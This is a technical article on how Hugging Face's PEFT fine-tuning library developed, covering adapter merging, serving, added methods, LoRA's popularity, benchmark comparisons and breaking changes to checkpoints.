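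Even an exact sum can work badly if two adapters change the same weight in opposite directions. PEFT 0.9.0 (February 2024) added methods that deal with such conflicts by discarding some of the learned values. TIES keeps the largest values from each adapter, finds the dominant sign at each position, and combines only the values with that sign. DARE sets random values to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Magnitude Prune, which Hugging Face based on both, keeps only the largest values. In the release notes on NewReleases, the company wrote that these methods "promise much better results" but gave no measurements.

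### Serving and swapping adapters

Since version 0.10.0, PEFT can process inputs meant for different adapters in the same batch. Users pass a list of adapter names, one for each input, and a reserved name selects the base model alone. Previously, a service that hosted one base model with several adapters had to process such requests separately or group them by adapter. With mixed batches, the compute-intensive multiplication by the frozen weights happens once for the entire batch.

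That approach keeps all the adapters in memory. Version 0.14.0 (December 2024) added hot-swapping, which overwrites the A and B matrices of a loaded adapter with those of another. It is mainly useful with torch.compile, a PyTorch function that analyzes a model and generates faster code for it. Adding an adapter normally changes the model's structure and makes PyTorch compile it again, which can take longer than generating an image. Hot-swapping keeps the structure the same and changes only the numbers. In his description of the equivalent feature in Diffusers, preserved in SemanticDiff's *[LoRA] Implement hot-swapping of LoRA*, Bossan gives compiled models as the main reason for it.

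According to NewReleases, the adapters for a compiled model at first needed the same rank and α because the compiled code had fixed both. The current Hugging Face Transformers documentation describes a looser requirement, in which the user states the highest rank in advance. Filling the unused rows and columns with zeros allows a smaller adapter to fit into the larger matrices without changing the product BA. PyTorch may still recompile the model if a new adapter targets more layers than the first one, so Hugging Face advises loading the adapter that targets the most layers first.

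### New maintainers and outside contributors

The release notes credit each change to a GitHub username, so they show how the work moved from one group of people to another. Mangrulkar, under the name pacman100, wrote the support for multiple adapters in version 0.3.0, while Belkada built most of the automated tests. Bossan's first contributions appeared two months later in 0.4.0 and included LoRA for models from outside Transformers. Bossan and Mangrulkar then shared the job of preparing releases for a time, with Bossan preparing version 0.6.0 and Mangrulkar 0.8.0.

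In version 0.12.0, Mangrulkar's only listed change was a documentation fix, and Belkada's were mostly to automated tests and documentation, according to NewReleases. In 0.14.0, Bossan wrote 46 of the 78 listed changes, and Mangrulkar and Belkada wrote none. These counts cover code submissions, not reviews or decisions.

Outside researchers had contributed from early on. Qingru Zhang, the first author of the AdaLoRA paper, added that method to version 0.3.0. For 0.8.0, Damjan Kalajdzievski contributed a version of LoRA that scales the learned change by α/√r instead of α/r, after finding that the usual factor shrinks the change too much at high ranks. Four other methods from 2024 illustrate how varied the additions became:

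| Method | Version | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| DoRA | 0.9.0 (February) | Separates the size of each weight vector from its direction, and uses LoRA to change the direction |
| BOFT | 0.11.0 (May) | Multiplies the weights by a trained rotation, built from several sparse matrices |
| VeRA | 0.11.0 (May) | Shares frozen random matrices among layers and trains only small scaling vectors |
| X-LoRA | 0.12.0 (July) | Learns how to mix several existing LoRA adapters as the model runs |

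VeRA can train far fewer parameters than LoRA, even at a higher rank. On a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, rank-256 VeRA trains 1,280 parameters (256 + 1,024), compared with 16,384 for rank-8 LoRA.

People other than the methods' inventors wrote some of this code. Bossan implemented DoRA, for example, and three outside contributors added BOFT, according to Safety. Dawid Kopiczko, VeRA's first author, extended PEFT's VeRA code in version 0.12.0 to handle layers of different shapes. With that release, Hugging Face also began labeling open issues for outside contributors and introduced an experimental way to attach custom LoRA layers without first adding them to PEFT.

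Each new method also gave the maintainers more code to keep correct. X-LoRA was released without documentation, and Hugging Face directed users to its tests to learn how to use it. Version 0.14.0 corrected OFT, the predecessor of BOFT, but the changes made OFT adapters created with earlier versions unusable. Hugging Face also corrected LoKr and recommended retraining LoKr adapters, although the old files still loaded.

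## New methods, benchmarks and LoRA's dominance in 2025 and 2026

Adding a method to PEFT used to mean editing many existing files as well as writing the method's own code. Version 0.15.0 (March 2025) reduced those edits to a single call to the function register_peft_method, according to the project's release notes (Hugging Face, *Releases*). By June 2026 the library offered more than 40 methods. Most users still chose LoRA, and the maintainers set out to measure whether it was the best choice.

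### Support for more models and libraries

PEFT originally attached LoRA only to whole layers. Many mixture-of-experts models store the weights of all their experts in one array instead of giving each expert its own linear layer, so the target_modules setting could not select those weights. Version 0.17.0 (August 2025) added target_parameters, a feature Hugging Face called experimental, which selects such arrays by name. Each expert needs its own pair of LoRA matrices, so an adapter of rank r for an array of E experts with d × k weights each has E × r(d + k) trained parameters. Three weeks later, version 0.17.1 blocked users from adding a second adapter of this kind because the first implementation had handled multiple adapters incorrectly.

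Version 0.18.0 (November 2025) gave other libraries a fixed set of functions to call, and Hugging Face promised to keep them backward compatible. Transformers and Diffusers call PEFT's code directly, so a change inside PEFT could break them. One of these functions, set_adapter, can now switch adapters on a model that has no PeftModel wrapper.

Transformers v5 does not work with PEFT versions before 0.18.0, so anyone using an older version had to upgrade PEFT along with Transformers. The documentation for Transformers 5.12 still lists 0.18.0 as the minimum.

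Some of the new methods solve problems that LoRA handles poorly. Trainable Tokens (0.15.0) trains the input vectors of a few chosen tokens, such as newly added markers for reasoning. Training ten tokens in mt0-large takes 10,240 parameters, compared with 256 million for the whole embedding layer. RandLoRA (0.16.0) combines fixed random matrices through small trained ones, so its weight updates are not limited to a low rank. SHiRA (0.17.0) trains only 1 to 2 percent of the individual weights. RoAd (0.18.0) rotates pairs of values in a layer's output and was the only method besides LoRA that could process inputs for different adapters in one batch.

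Hugging Face's *FEAT Add cartridges to PEFT* records that Cartridges was added in January 2026. This method trains a compressed key-value cache to stand in for a long text, using the same underlying code as prefix tuning. According to piwheels, the next feature release was 0.19.0, on 14 April, so Cartridges probably first reached users then. Version 0.20.0 followed in July, and Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* still listed it as the latest stable version in late August.

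### How LoRA dominates

*Beyond LoRA*, a Hugging Face blog post of 18 June 2026, includes estimates of LoRA's popularity. In a sample of model cards, the pages that describe models on Hugging Face's site, 20,834 mentioned exactly one technique for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and 20,509 of those (98.4 percent) mentioned LoRA. Hugging Face also examined 10,000 files from an outside site for image models and identified 7,111 as LoRA, 363 as LoCon and 11 as DoRA. LoRA made up 95 percent of these identified adapters, or 100 percent if the definition includes LoCon, which extends LoRA to convolutional layers, and DoRA, which also builds on LoRA.

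Both figures measure the popularity of the technique, not of the library. A card that mentions LoRA may describe an adapter trained with other software. The sample also leaves out cards that name no technique, so it cannot show how many people use parameter-efficient fine-tuning or the PEFT library.

For the third estimate, which does concern PEFT, Hugging Face searched GitHub for code that imports one of the library's configuration classes. LoRA accounted for 71.3 percent of the results, followed by LoHa with 3.7 percent and AdaLoRA with 3.5 percent. LoRA's share may be lower here because GitHub has many research projects and test files that use several methods, while model cards mostly describe finished models.

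Hugging Face considered two possible explanations for LoRA's popularity. LoRA may work best, or it may keep attracting new users because it came early and gained the most tutorials and the best support in other software. Published comparisons could not settle which explanation was right. Nearly every method in PEFT has a paper reporting that it beats LoRA, but the papers use different tasks and compare different methods, and researchers have reason to tune their own method more carefully than the others.

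### Hugging Face's benchmark

The maintainers therefore built their own comparison, in which every method gets the same base model, data, code and hardware. In the language task, Llama-3.2-3B trains on MetaMathQA, a collection of math questions with worked solutions, and then answers the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. The base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so it must learn both to reason in steps and to give its answer in the expected form. Hugging Face records accuracy, memory use, running time and the size of the adapter file. The live results page, *PEFT method comparison*, also reports forgetting, measured by how well the model predicts a sample of Wikipedia text after training.

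| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| BEFT | 32.9% | 20.2 GB |
| Ordinary LoRA | 48.1% | 22.5 GB |
| Rank-stabilized LoRA | 53.2% | 22.6 GB |
| Lily | 54.9% | 25.6 GB |

BEFT trains only bias terms. Lily lets each A matrix work with B matrices from several layers. Rank-stabilized LoRA, the variant from PEFT 0.8.0, scales the learned change by α/√r. It uses the square root because BA is a sum of r terms, and if these behave roughly like independent random quantities, their sum grows with √r rather than r.

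Hugging Face presents the results as a Pareto frontier. A method is on the frontier if no other method beats it on accuracy or memory without doing worse on the other. BEFT, rank-stabilized LoRA and Lily are all on it, but that is a weak recommendation. Choosing BEFT over rank-stabilized LoRA saves 2.4 GB but loses 20 percentage points of accuracy, which few users would accept. Lily is 1.7 points more accurate than rank-stabilized LoRA but uses 3 GB more memory. Even that gain is uncertain, because GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions, so an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone.

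The 5-point gap between the two forms of LoRA is harder to attribute to chance. Hugging Face advises against the ordinary form because of this gap, but the two runs probably differed in rank as well as scaling. *FEAT Convert non-LoRA PEFT adapters to LoRA*, Hugging Face's code and documentation for a later feature, reports scores on the same task that nearly match the two in the benchmark, with 52.9 percent for rank-stabilized LoRA at rank 64 and 48.2 percent for an adapter trained directly at rank 32. Rank cannot explain the whole gap, because the trained rank-64 adapter still scored 51.5 percent after Hugging Face compressed it to rank 32. Since a rank-32 adapter can score higher than 48 percent, part of the gap must come from training.

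LoRA-FA, added in 0.16.0, also reduces LoRA's memory use, with an optimizer that freezes A and trains only B. The gradient for B depends on the product Ax, which has r numbers, while the gradient for A requires the full input x. With A frozen, the GPU does not have to keep x to compute A's gradient. Peak memory fell to 20.2 GB, the same as for BEFT, though the blog post gives no accuracy for this run.

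The image task is to train FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, an image generator, to draw a particular cat plushy in new settings. The main score compares the generated images with held-out pictures of the toy. OFT, which multiplies the base weights by a trained rotation, scored 0.708 and used 9.01 GB. LoRA scored 0.697 and used 9.97 GB, so OFT beat it on both measures and LoRA was off the frontier. OFT's memory saving of about 10 percent is more convincing than its lead of only 0.011 in the score. In the same post, Hugging Face describes two image scores that differ by 0.008 as "virtually identical".

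### The effect of the learning rate

The results of a benchmark like this also depend on how well each method's settings are chosen. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, matters most. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants, trying learning rates across several orders of magnitude.

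Their results for PiSSA on math problems show how a fixed rate can mislead. PiSSA starts A and B from the largest components of the base model's weight matrix instead of from random numbers and zeros. These are the accuracies for Gemma-3-1B at rank 128 with a batch size of 64:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
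| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

Comparing PiSSA and LoRA at a single learning rate can be misleading. PiSSA scores 3 points higher than LoRA at 0.0002 and 4 points lower at 0.0011, but the difference is 0.2 points when each method uses its best rate. For Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another, and the gaps on larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, stayed below 2 points.

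A simple model explains why the best learning rates differ. Near a minimum, the loss in one direction behaves like ½λθ², where θ is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η turns θ into (1 − ηλ)θ. The distance shrinks if η is below 2/λ and grows if it is above, so a method that starts where the loss is more sharply curved needs a lower learning rate. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues found that the curvature at the start of training was about ten times higher for PiSSA than for LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was ten times lower.

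The same reasoning applies to rank-stabilized LoRA. At rank 64 and with the same α, its scaling factor is eight times that of ordinary LoRA. Adam's step size barely depends on the scale of the gradients, so early in training the effect is much like raising the learning rate for B eightfold. Ordinary LoRA might close much of the 5-point gap in Hugging Face's benchmark with a higher learning rate. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by setting α equal to r, which keeps ordinary LoRA's scaling factor at 1 for every rank.

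*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the 20 variants it tested, in more than 3,000 experiments covering text generation and both text and image classification. Lee and colleagues still saw DoRA gain about 1 point over LoRA at rank 8, and noted that a variant may be better at preserving what the model already knew. Both studies concentrated on methods related to LoRA, so they provide little evidence about OFT's lead on the image task.

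Hugging Face cites the learning-rate study in its post and concedes that its choice of settings may favor some methods. It replies that a fair search over so many methods is difficult, and that anyone who knows better settings can submit them. Adding an experiment requires only writing a new configuration file and running the existing script. Such submissions should correct some unfair results over time, but methods with enthusiastic contributors will probably get more tuning than others.

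### PEFT-Bench

*PEFT-Bench*, an independent benchmark, covers more tasks but fewer methods. Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) used it to test seven methods on 27 datasets of language understanding, math and programming, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LoRA had the highest average score, 80.1 out of 100. LNTuning, which trains only the normalization layers, scored 77.8 with 266,240 trained parameters, compared with LoRA's 14.7 million. BitFit, which trains only biases, scored 75.3, and (IA)³ scored 74.7. The three soft-prompt methods scored between 45.9 and 51.7.

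The group also combined performance and cost into one number:

score = P / [(1 + p/500 million)(1 + f/10 trillion)(1 + m/94 GB)]

P is the average performance, p the number of trained parameters, f the extra operations when the model runs, and m the memory used in training. On this measure, LNTuning scored 60.19, BitFit 60.10 and LoRA 60.08, which is practically a tie. The order depends on the measure's weights, and LoRA came first when Belanec and colleagues gave the parameter count less weight.

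All seven methods used the same learning rate, 0.00005. The soft-prompt methods sometimes collapsed into giving the same answer every time, and the group expected tuning for each dataset to help. The low scores of the soft-prompt methods therefore reflect how hard they are to use with default settings, not how well they can perform.

Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, from 79.2 percent for the unadapted model to 69.1 percent with LoRA. Hugging Face's benchmark, by contrast, uses training to teach the reasoning. The difference is largely due to the starting model, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct could already solve these problems, while Hugging Face started with a smaller model that had no instruction training.

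### Converting other adapters to LoRA

A user who finds a better method than LoRA may be unable to deploy it, because vLLM, a popular program for serving language models to many users, loads only LoRA adapters. To work around this, PEFT added the function save_as_lora, which converts other adapters to LoRA. The code came after Cartridges, so it probably also first appeared in version 0.19.0.

For each layer, PEFT computes the full change that the adapter makes to the weight matrix, then uses SVD to reduce it to a new A and B, as it does when combining several adapters. Users can set one rank for all layers or a threshold between 0 and 1. With a threshold, each layer gets the rank at which its largest singular values add up to that fraction of the total.

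Conversion usually loses some accuracy. Hugging Face tested it on a LoHa adapter that scored 41.9 percent on GSM8K. The converted adapter scored 37.6 percent at rank 8 and 40.1 percent at rank 32. A higher rank gives a closer approximation, yet the score fell to 39.2 percent at rank 64, so some of these differences must be noise. Conversion works only for linear layers and for methods that add a change to the weights, which excludes soft prompts.

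### Broken checkpoints

Less popular methods also proved less stable. Version 0.14.0 had already made older OFT adapters unusable, and in July 2025 version 0.16.0 did so again with a rewrite that made OFT faster and reduced its memory use. Users had to retrain their adapters or stay on an older version of PEFT. Version 0.18.0 then changed OFT's calculations slightly, and Hugging Face again recommended retraining, although old files still loaded. OFT beat LoRA on the image task, so anyone who adopted it early for its quality would have faced three such changes in less than a year.

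PEFT 0.14.0, released in December 2024, added Bone, a method that shares one small trained matrix among blocks of a weight matrix. Eight months later, Hugging Face deprecated Bone in favor of a successor, MiSS, citing MiSS's good results in Hugging Face's own benchmark. It scheduled Bone's removal for 0.19.0 and provided a script to convert old adapters.

A more serious error affected soft prompts. Until version 0.17.0, PEFT ignored the modules_to_save setting for these methods, which normally makes it train and save a classifier's new output layer. The layer therefore kept its random starting weights during training, and loading the adapter later would have produced a different random layer. Anyone who compared soft prompts with LoRA on such a classifier may have underestimated soft prompts.

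### Adoption beyond LoRA users

PEFT's repository had 21,116 stars and 295 contributors in May 2026, according to beam's *Is huggingface/peft still actively maintained?* (2026). By early July it had about 21,400 stars and 2,400 forks, according to dev.co, which profiles software projects. Stars are bookmarks, so they show interest more than use.

Software that builds on PEFT is better evidence. LLaMA-Factory, Axolotl and Unsloth, three popular tools for fine-tuning language models, all depend on PEFT. *PEFT-Factory* (Belanec, Srba and Bielikova, 2026) extends LLaMA-Factory to run the experiments for PEFT-Bench and takes its ready-made methods from PEFT. Ludwig's *Advanced PEFT Adapters* describes a similar arrangement in Ludwig, a framework in which users define models in configuration files.

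PEFT's file format has spread to software that trains adapters without the library. Thinking Machines, an AI company, provides a way to convert adapters from its training service, Tinker, to PEFT's format. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.conversion.peft_bridge* documents functions that convert adapters from the company's own training software to PEFT's format and create a matching adapter_config.json. PEFT can load these converted adapters, and their model cards may well mention LoRA, even though they were trained without PEFT.

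Researchers who design new methods have more reason to use another library. LoRAFactory's developers, He and colleagues, found PEFT's code cluttered, deeply nested and hard to extend, and its selection of LoRA variants limited. Their library implements more than 50 variants as extensions of one basic LoRA class. They had a competing library to promote, but a library that must support many layer types, quantization formats and old adapter files is bound to be harder to modify than one built for experiments. They still credited PEFT with useful features beyond training, such as serving several LoRA adapters at once.
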